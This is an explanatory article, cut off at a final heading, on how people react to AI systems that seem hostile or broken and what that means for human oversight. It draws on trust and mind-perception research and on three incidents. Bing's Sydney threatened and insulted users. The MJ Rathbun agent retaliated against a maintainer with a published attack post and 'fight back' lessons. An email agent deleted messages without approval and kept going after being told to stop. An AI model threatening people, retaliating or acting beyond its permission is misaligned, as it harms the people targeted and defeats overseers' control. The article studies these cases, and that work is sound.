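# How people react to AI systems that seem hostile or broken, and what this does to oversight

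## What does it mean to perceive an AI system as hostile or malfunctioning?

People who use or supervise AI systems sometimes find that one threatens them, insults them, deletes their files or behaves erratically. They respond with fear, anger, unease, pity or amusement, and those feelings can affect what they do next. *Perceived hostility* is a person's judgement that a system means harm or opposes them, whether or not it does. A *malfunction* is behaviour that departs from what the system's makers or users intended, whatever the cause. Well-known cases include Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, and two AI agents, which are systems that take actions by themselves, such as sending messages or running code. One agent, MJ Rathbun, published an attack on a programmer. The other was an assistant that began deleting its user's email.

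These reactions matter because the people who have them can often act. An *overseer* is responsible for watching a system and correcting or stopping it when needed. An *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the system and can keep it going. An *intervention* is anything either of them does to correct, limit, pause or stop it. Reactions vary widely between people. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) describes some chatbot users who respond with trust and warmth and others who respond with suspicion and fear.

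### Broken, unpredictable or hostile

Suppose a customer-service chatbot answers a question about a refund with an insult. The customer may conclude that it is broken and can't do its job, that it is unpredictable and might answer properly next time but nobody can say when it won't, or that it intends to harm her. People confuse these judgements, though each needs different evidence. Testers can find out whether the chatbot is broken by asking it questions with known answers, and how much it varies by sending the same request fifty times. Neither test reveals much about its aims. To learn about those, someone would have to look at what it does across many situations, especially where the suspected aim and the assigned task would lead to different behaviour.

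The judgements also call for different remedies. A calculator that always adds one to the answer is broken but predictable, so its owner can subtract one. An unpredictable system needs limits on what it can affect. If a system really did pursue a harmful goal, fixing its latest error would leave the goal in place.

*Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025) makes a related distinction between functional badness (a machine that has failed, glitched or performs poorly) and moral badness (a machine that violates a moral norm, whether or not it can understand morality). Banks interviewed 28 non-experts and showed them seven mock ChatGPT conversations. In one, the AI locks a worker out of leisure activities for 48 hours so that he will meet a deadline. Participants disagreed about which kind of badness they were seeing. One erratic scenario seemed hostile to some, unhelpful to others and like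 a malfunction to others still. Banks also notes how easily users turn a functional fault into a moral one when they describe it, as when a user calls a missing response a *refusal* to respond.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research, suggests how people get from one judgement to another. It sorts the information that supports trust into performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). In human relationships, the counterpart of purpose is benevolence, the sense that the other party is on one's side. These categories match the three judgements only loosely, since the review puts predictability under performance. But it also describes how people infer the way a machine works from what it does, and then infer its purpose from the way it works. Someone who sees one strange output can therefore go from thinking the system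 failed to thinking it wants something, without any new evidence.

People readily see intention in AI behaviour, but this does not show that an AI system has intentions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human traits to these systems, makes this distinction and treats the claim that an AI system has intentions as needing its own support.

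### Seeming dangerous and being dangerous

An AI system can do great damage without any ill will, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question. Depending on its design and constraints, a system may achieve an ordinary objective more effectively if it gains resources or keeps running, and people could suffer as a result. The paper adds that this doesn't follow for every capable AI.

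How dangerous a system is and how dangerous it seems are therefore separate scales. The examples below are invented.

| | Seems harmless | Seems dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Is harmless | A recipe assistant with access to nothing but recipes suggests soup. | A museum chatbot that can only look up exhibits tells a visitor that it knows where she lives. |
| Is dangerous | A courteous agent at a water company files tidy reports and copies the control-room passwords to a public page. | An agent with access to a hospital pharmacy sends abuse to the staff and changes patients' doses. |

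In the matched cases, an overseer who goes by appearances will do roughly the right thing. The risk with the museum chatbot is a *false alarm*, an unneeded intervention. Withdrawing the chatbot does little harm, but the same reflex applied to a useful system could do a lot, and dealing with the chatbot's threats takes time away from the water company. The risk with the water company's agent is a *miss*, a real failure that people leave running because nothing about the agent prompts them to look.

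How a system appears does carry some information. If a bank moves money with the same model the museum uses, the threat to the visitor is a good reason to examine the bank's copy. But the decision to stop a system should depend on how likely serious harm is and what would be lost by stopping it, which is the idea behind an *intervention threshold*. The tone of a message is only a clue to how likely that harm is.

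*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to dangerous-looking and harmless-looking faults in a low-stakes experiment. Thirty-six people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that failed the visible checks, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily spotted the visible failures, helped by a comment beside the failed checks that exposed the problem. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, although the researchers had told them in advance that the checks covered only basic functionality.

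In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect survived, the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had dealt with a defect, averaging 10.8 minutes for those they resolved and 5.8 for those they missed. A visible failure may also have made participants briefly more attentive. They caught 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The last figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence of how fast vigilance fades. A bug in a laboratory exercise is also very different from a leaked password, but the study does show that people can miss a fault while feeling sure of their work.

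### Trust, reliance and automation bias

In ordinary speech, "she trusts the autopilot" can mean that she believes in it or that she has left it on. Lee and See call the first trust and the second reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will serve a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to its mistakes. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on the system's output or leaving it to work. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. A pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to engage it, and a clerk may distrust a scoring tool but follow it because every override means paperwork. So a fall in trust on a questionnaire doesn't show that anyone has stopped using the system.

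Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's abilities, and distrust falls short of them. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, introduced the standard terms for the resulting behaviour. *Misuse* is overreliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a job without regard to how the people left in it will perform. As an example of misuse, Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. For disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

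Lee and See also ask how *specific* trust is. An accountant with highly specific trust might stop consulting a chatbot about tax law after a wrong answer but keep using it for spelling. When trust is less specific, one failure lowers trust in the whole system. A chatbot's insult is little evidence of how well it does arithmetic, but a user might still never ask it to add again.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system says or does without enough checking. It produces errors of omission, where people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they act on the system's bad advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments, found the bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. The bias also occurs with newer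 tools. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

This research has limits when applied to chatbots. Fabes and colleagues point out that researchers developed it mainly for machines with bounded tasks and outputs that are fairly easy to measure. An autopilot does not remember past conversations or adapt to the pilot's moods, and nobody had to ask whether a navigation system was hostile.

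### Agency and experience

That last question belongs to *mind perception*, the study of how people come to see another being as having a mind. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 completed online surveys in which people compared 13 characters two at a time. The characters included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgement, such as which character the respondent liked more.

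The ratings of 18 capacities fell along two dimensions, *experience* and *agency*, which together explained 97% of the variance. Experience covers hunger, fear, pain, rage, joy and other feelings. Agency covers self-control, planning, memory, communication and thought. Respondents rated God high in agency and low in experience.

The more agency a character seemed to have, the more respondents thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience). How painful they would find it to harm the character correlated mainly with how much experience it seemed to have (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). This suggests that people would blame a chatbot whose messages look like plotting and be reluctant to switch off one whose messages look like suffering, though the same chatbot can produce both kinds of message within a minute.

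These findings call for caution because the correlations are based on 13 characters, only one of them a machine, and the surveys predate modern chatbots by many years. Other psychologists have since argued that agency and experience describe how people tell different beings apart, and that people divide mental life itself into something more like body, heart and mind. The two dimensions remain useful for the question of whom to blame and whom to spare.

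### What an overseer needs

Laws and guidelines often require human oversight without specifying what would make it effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the purpose of oversight, and argues that a person reduces risk effectively if and only if they meet four conditions.

- *Causal power*: they can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that isn't connected to anything does not count.
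- *Epistemic access*: they know enough about the system, the risk and the available interventions to choose a suitable one. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
- *Self-control*: they can decide on a course of action and carry it through, which takes attention and a sound state of mind.
- *Fitting intentions*: they want to reduce the risk, with due regard for users and others whom the decision affects.

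All of these come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

Emotion most directly affects self-control and fitting intentions. Fear can leave an overseer unable to settle on a course of action or keep to it, which is a loss of self-control in this sense. An angry overseer may aim to punish the machine instead of reducing risk, and one who feels pity may aim to spare it. The overseer may then do the wrong thing despite having full power and full knowledge. Emotion also affects knowledge, but less directly, since an alarmed person looks hard at whatever caused the alarm and may neglect the rest.

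Sterz and colleagues do not list fear, anger or pity among their factors, so including them here extends their account. The closest factors they do list support this extension. In their overview, exhaustion, lack of motivation and automation bias weaken knowledge, self-control and intentions but do not weaken causal power. On their view, a factory worker who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot would injure a colleague, still counts as self-controlled, so a fast, frightened intervention may still be a good one.

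Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, note that the literature has examined the technical and organisational sides of oversight far more than overseers' self-control and willingness to fit the role. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests using job design to address these, with stimulating work and autonomy to support self-control and a satisfying role to encourage the right intentions. This seems a sensible way to address boredom, but it is less clear how it would help an overseer whose system has just threatened her.

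### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the research uses *vignettes*, short written scenarios that participants read and judge. In a vignette from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user gives an AI system an innocuous goal, and the system causes financial losses by choosing a harmful way to reach it. Participants rated the AI as more of a cause than the user, and more to blame. Vignettes are cheap, and researchers can change one detail at a time to see which ones affect people's judgements. But this experiment used only one version of the story, so it doesn't show whether people blamed the AI because it seemed to intend the harm, because it broke a norm or because it acted last. Vignettes also can't show what people would do with a real system that they could switch off.

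*Laboratory studies with robots* can get closer to that, because the machine is in the room and the experimenter can record whether a participant switches it off and how long they hesitate. These studies usually have small samples and staged situations, in which participants may assume that nothing truly bad will happen. *Experiments with chatbots and agents* can include more people and log every action. They can also compare what people report with what they did, as Dissanayake and colleagues did when they compared participants' confidence with the defects they missed. Their participants also wore a smartwatch, but its heart and breathing measures did not distinguish the defects people fixed from the ones they missed.

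*Incident reports* involve real stakes, which experiments lack. But Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, note that incident databases draw heavily on news stories and so probably favour cases that are novel, emotive or centred on a human story. To avoid relying on news stories, they searched more than 183,000 posts on X for transcripts of *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what developers or users want. They identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026, with 4.9 times as many in the last month as in the first.

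Their method still counts misbehaviour only if a user noticed it, thought it worth sharing and described it in words the search would catch. The transcripts are good evidence that a behaviour occurred, especially the shared links, which users can't doctor as they can a screenshot. They are much weaker evidence of why it occurred, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell scheming from malfunction.

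## What happened when chatbots and agents turned on people?

Three incidents are unusually well documented because the people involved published transcripts, screenshots or activity logs soon afterwards. The chatbot in the 2023 case could only produce text, while the two agents from 2026 could also publish posts and delete messages.

### Sydney, February 2023

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a new version of its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers. It included a chatbot built on a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Testers soon found that the chatbot would call itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal name for it, and that in long conversations it could become argumentative, needy or threatening.

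Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to Bing's new chatbot for about two hours on the evening of 14 February. A week earlier he had written that the new Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. This time he deliberately tested the chatbot's limits. He brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of a person that holds hidden desires, and asked what the chatbot's would be like. It replied that it was tired of being controlled by the Bing team and wanted to be alive. Later it declared that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. Roose answered that he and his wife had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner, and the chatbot called the dinner boring. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave him advice and then went back to declaring its love.

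Roose (2023), in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, reported that he had trouble sleeping after the conversation. He remained uneasy even though he did not think the chatbot, Sydney, was sentient, knew that such models work by predicting text, and admitted that he had pushed it well beyond ordinary use. He worried that a system like this might learn to influence people and talk some of them into harmful acts, whether or not it meant what it wrote.

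The chatbot threatened other testers. Billy Perrigo (2023) described two of these exchanges for Time magazine in *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users*. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had published the chatbot's confidential instructions, asked for its opinion of him, and it called him a threat to its security and privacy. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, recorded a message, which then vanished, telling him that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. In *Is Bing too belligerent?*, Matt O'Brien (2023) of the Associated Press reported that the chatbot had compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s.

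The chatbot could search the web and write replies, but it had no tools for hacking anyone or messaging an employer, so it could not have carried out these threats by itself. Its replies could still harm a user who was vulnerable or believed them, though that danger was smaller than the one it described.

Any of these people could close the window, but only Microsoft could change or withdraw the chatbot. It had taken its Twitter chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, but it kept this one running. In *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, posted the day before Roose's article appeared, Microsoft (2023) acknowledged that users could provoke replies outside "our designed tone" in sessions of 15 or more questions. It gave two reasons: long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. Microsoft added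 that the mirroring took a lot of prompting and that most people would never run into it.

On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and fifty per day, a turn being one question and one reply. It justified the limits by saying that only about 1% of conversations had fifty or more messages. The limits were blunt but reasonable for an operator that knows when a system misbehaves but doesn't fully know why. They cut off the long conversations in which most of the trouble had occurred and left ordinary searches alone. Four days later Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and sixty per day, explaining that many users wanted longer chats back, and it kept raising them over the following months.

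Some users had taken Sydney's side from the beginning. One Reddit user told the chatbot that it could not remember past conversations, and it responded with what read like distress, asking why it had to be Bing Search. Readers who saw exchanges like this felt sorry for it. When Microsoft introduced the limits, users on the Bing forum reacted in ways that Benj Edwards (2023) compared to the stages of grief in *Microsoft "lobotomized" AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren't happy*, an article for Ars Technica. Some blamed journalists, including Roose, for the restrictions. For users who had sided with Sydney, the worst loss was that the chatbot would no longer discuss itself or its feelings.

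Nobody measured how much of the protest came from pity. Some users who wanted longer chats may have been mourning Sydney, while others may just have had complicated questions. Fascination also played a part. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, spent an evening coaxing out the Sydney persona. He enjoyed the exchange, including the insults, and called it "the most surprising and mind-blowing computer experience of my life".

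### MJ Rathbun, February 2026

Three years later, an AI system could publish a hostile piece of writing on the public internet without a person posting it. MJ Rathbun was an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that connects an AI model to a person's computer, accounts and messaging apps so the model can do tasks with little supervision. The agent's anonymous operator had set it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and submit the fixes to the projects.

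One of those projects was matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The agent submitted a change intended to make part of it faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires a human who understands any new code. He later explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts, that he had also written up this small task as an exercise for new programmers, and had spent longer on the write-up than the fix would have taken. The maintainers eventually decided that the speed gain was too fragile to justify the change, whoever submitted it.

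The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, ego and insecurity. It linked to the post in a comment under the closed request. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced the comment, which ended with "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), another post on the agent's site, recounts the episode as a battle. It has a section headed "Counterattack" and a list of lessons that includes "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". Its next steps include checking whether Shambaugh "doubles down" and documenting future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights". In the same brisk style, the post then lists the day's obstacles, including a wrongly formatted web address and a command that only worked with its full file path. The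 first half would be good evidence of a grudge if it came from a person's diary, but coming from a language model, it shows that the agent wrote as if it held a grudge and acted accordingly, which was enough to cause trouble for Shambaugh.

Willison wrote that Shambaugh found the situation both amusing and alarming. In his first post, Shambaugh allowed that AI agents acting out anger can be funny, but wrote that "the appropriate emotional response is terror". PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* quoted this remark, which spread more widely than any other. Shambaugh also asked what such an agent could do with real secrets, and how many people would pay to keep an affair, or a false accusation, from reaching their families.

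In March, Jim Weiss interviewed Shambaugh for a magazine for actuaries. In the interview, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026), Shambaugh says that he "was never fearful at all". He had recognised that the attack's author was an AI agent, so he did not imagine an unhinged person who might come after him. He was bothered by the thought of other people reading the attack and believing it, and by what the same technology would do to people less ready for it. This is consistent with his statement about terror if he meant it as a judgement about where the technology was heading, rather than as fear of MJ Rathbun.

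In a reply to the operator, quoted in Theahura's newsletter post *Tech Things*, Shambaugh wrote that the situation had "completely upended my life", but that he did not expect lasting damage. He credited his preparation, saying that he already used AI coding tools, had been following OpenClaw, had removed his details from data brokers and frozen his credit reports, and had time to draft a reply the same day. Someone who thought an obsessive stranger had written the post would have had a much harder time.

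His concern about other readers had some basis. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion on GitHub, the site where the project keeps its code. He did not sample or count the comments systematically, and people who follow a link to an angry post may differ from people who read the reply. The pattern is still plausible, because readers who followed the direct link saw a well-constructed complaint without the reason for the rejection.

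Some commenters sided with the agent without sympathizing with it, because they thought good code should be accepted whoever wrote it. But one reader of Shambaugh's blog objected to calling such agents malicious and considered them victims. Someone replying to *Tech Things* was "perversely comforted" because the failure was so human, and worried less about failures they could understand.

### Who could have stopped MJ Rathbun

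Shambaugh could reject the agent's code and publish his side of the story, but he could not switch the agent off, and at first he did not know who could. The agent posted an apology, but the attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

The operator later came forward, still anonymously, and described supervising the agent very lightly. The operator called the project a kind of social experiment and said that most messages to the agent were five or ten words long. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. When the agent reported that the reaction was negative, the operator's only response, by this account, was "you should act more professional". Shambaugh noted that the operator never explained why the agent kept running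 for six days after the attack.

The operator is the only source for the claim that this was the only correction. A comment the agent posted includes further guidance to work things out with maintainers and not waste "tokens" (the units of text that AI companies charge for) on arguing. Shambaugh thought the comment was too confused to rely on, since it also described the agent as deploying itself and giving itself the guidance. In both accounts, the correction came after the attack and addressed how the agent argued, but did not remove its ability to publish.

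The operator also released the agent's "soul" document, a plain-English file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality and that the agent can edit. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to let humans or AI bully it. Its one stated rule began "Don't be an asshole." It contained no instruction to attack anybody. The operator did not know when the line about standing down was added, so either the operator or the agent might have written it.

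How far had the agent acted alone? Shambaugh put rough odds on three explanations:

- 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator directing or approving it;
- 20% that the operator told it to, or saw the attack coming and approved;
- 5% that there was no autonomous agent and a person wrote the post or prompted a chatbot for it.

His main evidence for the 75% was the agent's activity log. The agent had worked for 59 hours with no real break and published the attack about eight hours in. The research and long posts also came too quickly for a person working by hand, and they contained the kind of invented details that language models produce. But the operator is anonymous, could have made up the document, and could have sent the agent instructions at any time. Nobody outside has seen logs beyond the agent's activity on GitHub.

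The 59 hours are strong evidence against a person typing everything, but much weaker evidence against a person typing one sentence at hour eight. Shambaugh grants in the interview with Weiss that someone could have been steering for part of the time, and Willison also pointed out that prompting an agent into this sort of thing is trivial. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) records the attack as an allegation and lists the deployer as unknown. The odds are best taken as the considered opinion of someone who was well informed but was also the target.

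Shambaugh argued that it hardly matters to the public whether the operator ordered the attack, since a tool that makes harassment easy is bad news either way. But it matters a lot for the narrower question of hostility, because if the operator did order the attack, a person meant to harm Shambaugh and used the agent to do it.

Shambaugh guessed that the operator let the agent run because, once the story spread, they were too interested in how the experiment would turn out to "pull the plug". The operator never said so, and embarrassment, neglect or fear of being identified could also explain the six days of inaction. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and GitHub to keep its account visible as a public record, and the account then went quiet.

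### Summer Yue's inbox, February 2026

Less than two weeks after the attack on Shambaugh, another OpenClaw agent deleted emails without permission while its owner watched. The owner, Summer Yue, was director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, where her job was to make AI systems do what people intend. She had tested the agent as an email assistant on what she called a "toy inbox", and it had worked there for weeks. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* describes how she came to trust it with small tasks. She then gave it access to her real inbox and told it to confirm before acting.

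On the social network X, Yue attributed the failure to *compaction*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session outgrows that limit, software such as OpenClaw routinely replaces the older text with a summary. She said her real inbox, which was far larger than the test one, triggered compaction, and the summary lost her instruction to wait for approval. The agent went on cleaning up the inbox without it. Weeks of success on the test inbox had given her little warning of this danger because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

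Yue's screenshots show part of the exchange. In one command, which Willison transcribed, the agent called its plan to trash everything in the inbox older than 15 February, except messages on its list to keep, a "nuclear option". Yue asked what was going on and told it "do not do that", but the deletions continued. Krebs on Security (2026) describes her as "frantically pleading" with the agent and ordering it to stop. In her own, more humorous account, posted on 23 February, she wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was working from "like I was defusing a bomb".

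She later told the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host", meaning she shut down every program involved on the computer where it ran.

She may have had a quicker way to stop OpenClaw. Another user told her on X that the single word "stop" makes it abort, though she might have needed to send it several times if tasks were queued. PC Gamer (2026) went through her screenshots and found several variations on the command but never the word by itself. It found this odd enough to raise the possibility that the episode was staged, but conceded that nobody knows how they will react in a panic. The omission seems weak grounds for suspicion, because someone watching her email disappear is likely to write what she would write to a person, who would understand "do not do that".

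In Sterz and colleagues' terms for effective oversight, Yue had the causal power to stop the agent, but only from one machine in another part of the building, and she didn't know one useful fact about the controls. Her expertise in AI safety did not help with either problem. She called it a "rookie mistake" and blamed overconfidence.

Accounts of the damage vary. Futurism's *Safety Last* describes the agent as holding Yue's "important" emails hostage, though nobody demanded a ransom. Other reports describe mass deletion. In her best-known post, Yue wrote that she watched the agent "speedrun deleting" her inbox, but she didn't say how many emails it deleted. The command in the screenshot used the word "trash", and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she could probably recover much of what was deleted. The evidence she gave doesn't show that she lost her inbox.

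Afterwards the agent apologised. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes it as writing "I violated it. You're right to be upset" and promising that it would not happen again. The agent wrote this in answer to Yue's complaint that it had deleted emails without her approval, so the message is weak evidence of what was going on during the deletion, even though it reads like an admission of knowingly breaking a rule. The promise is even less reliable, because the next large inbox could trigger the same loss unless she changed the setup.

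### Feelings and the power to stop

People in these cases reacted with fear, sympathy and curiosity, and the most alarmed were those who had little or only distant control over the system. Roose lost sleep over a chatbot he could stop using but not change, and Shambaugh warned of terror about an agent whose owner he couldn't find. Microsoft and MJ Rathbun's operator, who did have control, treated the problem partly as one of manners. Microsoft wrote about its "designed tone", the operator asked for more professional behaviour, and both systems kept running.

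Yue was the exception, as she was the operator, the overseer and the person losing her email. She also acted fastest. People may well stop a system sooner when they bear the harm themselves, but her case differs in other ways that would also explain her speed. She was watching the harm grow by the second, and she had no reason to want the agent to continue. Microsoft had a new product that many testers liked, and MJ Rathbun's operator heard of the attack only after it was public.

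Readers sympathized with the two systems that wrote at length about how people had treated them. They could side with Sydney's distress and MJ Rathbun's talk of discrimination, but Yue's agent sent terminal commands and a short apology, and most of the jokes were at Yue's expense. Curiosity led Thompson to spend an evening talking with Sydney, and it may have kept MJ Rathbun running, if Shambaugh guessed right.

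All three cases became famous partly because a columnist, a software engineer and a safety researcher knew how to document what had happened and had an audience. Someone without those advantages might be just as frightened, or lose just as much, but leave no record beyond a support ticket.

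## Why does a misbehaving machine seem to have intentions?

People scolded machines long before machines could answer. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) cites research from 2003 in which 79% of people scolded their computer when it failed to do what they wanted, and 73% cursed it. Probably few of them thought the computer was listening, but they talked to it as if it had chosen to misbehave. People who read Sydney's messages or MJ Rathbun's blog had much more reason to see intentions behind the behavior.

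### A mind as an explanation

Waytz and colleagues trace the habit of seeing intentions in machines to *effectance motivation*, the basic desire to deal competently with one's surroundings by understanding, predicting and controlling them. On their account, when a machine does something unexpected, its user wants to know why and what it will do next. She may know little about how it works, but she knows a great deal about people, especially herself, and that knowledge comes to mind easily, so she reasons about the machine as she would about a person. If she decides that a printer is being stubborn, for example, unrelated paper jams seem to form a pattern, and the printer feels more manageable.

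People don't see intentions in everything that goes wrong. The thing has to be able to remind them of a person, and if a better explanation is available, the same desire to understand can lead them to that instead. Summer Yue blamed compaction for the deletion of her email, so she didn't need a motive to explain it. Someone who had never heard of compaction would have had fewer explanations to choose from.

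Waytz and colleagues tested the account in six studies, beginning with a survey of students about their own computers. Among 49 students, those whose computers gave trouble more often were more likely to say that the computer appeared to have "a mind of its own" (a correlation of 0.52). Among another 63, those with more frequent trouble were more likely to say that the computer behaved as if it had beliefs and desires (0.34). But students who know little about computers might both run into more trouble and describe their computers more loosely, so the survey can't show that the trouble caused the impression.

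The second study kept the machines the same and changed only their descriptions. Thirty-two people read about 30 robotic gadgets, half described as operating predictably and half as operating unpredictably. One gadget was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. In the predictable version, the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of her when she pressed snooze. In the unpredictable version, it did one or the other. Participants rated to what extent each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, with instructions to take the questions literally.

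The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 on a seven-point scale and the predictable ones 1.69. The difference was statistically reliable but small, and both averages were close to 1, which meant "not at all". The same participants found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so unpredictability didn't raise ratings in general.

A third study scanned the brains of 23 people while they judged similar gadgets. Only one area, centred on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, responded more to the unpredictable gadgets. People use this region when they think about other people's minds, so Waytz and colleagues suggest that "a mind of its own" may be more than a metaphor. This is suggestive at best because, as they acknowledge, the same region also handles rewards and errors of prediction. Their better evidence is that activity there rose and fell with activity in a wider network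 for thinking about minds. Four of the 23 participants gave every gadget the lowest possible rating.

In the fourth study, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum asked ten yes-or-no questions of what they believed was the operating system of a robot, Asimo. The answers were random, but in fixed proportions. When Asimo said yes half the time, visitors rated how much of a mind it had at 1.87 out of 5. The ratings were 1.57 when it said yes to eight questions and 1.26 when it said no to eight. The gap between 1.87 and 1.57 was too small to be reliable by itself, so this evidence is weaker than the overall result implies.

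The fifth study is the most relevant to oversight because it varied how much people needed to predict a machine while keeping the machine the same. Sixty-three people watched the same videos of a robot doing things such as putting dishes away or taking a beer from the refrigerator. Some of them had to guess what it would do next and earned a dollar for each correct guess. They rated its mind at an average of 2.20 out of 7, compared with 1.65 for those who only watched. The paid guessers also tended to rate the robot as more efficient, and the analysis could not establish that the effect was specific to humanlike qualities. Still, an overseer's job is to anticipate what a system will do, so if this result carries over, the job may make her more inclined to see a mind in the system.

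The last study tested whether seeing a mind in something helps people understand it. Forty-two people watched videos of a dog, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes. The instructions told them to treat two of the four as humanlike and to describe the other two objectively. They felt that they understood the two they treated as humanlike better and could better predict their behavior. The researchers measured only this feeling, not whether the predictions were accurate. An overseer who decides that an agent is sulking may therefore feel that she understands it but be unable to predict whether it will delete the next file.

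### Why the intention seems to be a bad one

The need to predict a machine's behaviour can explain why a user attributes a mind to it, but not why the user thinks that mind is hostile, since a favour can be just as unexpected as an insult.

In *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (Morewedge, 2009), participants played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Participants then judged whether their partner was a human or a computer, and they more often believed it was a human after an unusually mean offer than after an unusually generous one. This held even when the human partners had no financial stake in the game, so participants weren't just reasoning that only a human would be greedy.

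In further experiments, participants gambled and judged whether another person, who had no stake in the result, had influenced the outcome. They were most likely to think so when they lost, although they knew that wins and losses were equally probable. According to *When Bad Things Happen*, Carnegie Mellon University's account of the research, it made no difference whether they had expected to win or lose. This suggests that surprise doesn't fully explain their judgments, and that a bad outcome prompts people to look for someone responsible even when they expected it. In the same account, Morewedge gives the example of a computer that deletes an important file. Its owner is prone to believe that it is out to get her, but she doesn't credit it with kindness when she finds a file easily.

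The example goes further than the experiments, which, as Waytz and colleagues (including Morewedge) point out, did not directly measure whether people attribute intentions to nonhuman things. In the ultimatum game, a bad offer made people suspect that a human was behind it. That is closer to the suspicion that somebody had ordered MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh than to the belief that the agent held a grudge. Both ideas attribute a bad event to someone or something that intended it. Given this bias, people would probably have suspected the operator whether or not he or she was responsible, but that doesn't show the suspicion was wrong.

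The tendency to see intentions in a misbehaving machine may start very early. *Agency Attribution in Infancy* (Hamlin and Baron, 2014) reports two experiments in which six-month-olds attributed agency to a mechanical claw that caused a bad outcome but not to one that caused a good outcome. Infants that young have little experience with people who mean harm, so the bias is unlikely to come only from such experience.

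People also tend to assume the worst about motives. *The Worst-Motive Fallacy* reports an experiment in which 323 participants expected fictional people with more than one motive to act on the worst one. If users reason about machines in the same way, someone whose agent has deleted her files may think it acted out of spite rather than to tidy up. But the characters in the experiment were human, and users might not be as suspicious of software.

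### Robots that cheat

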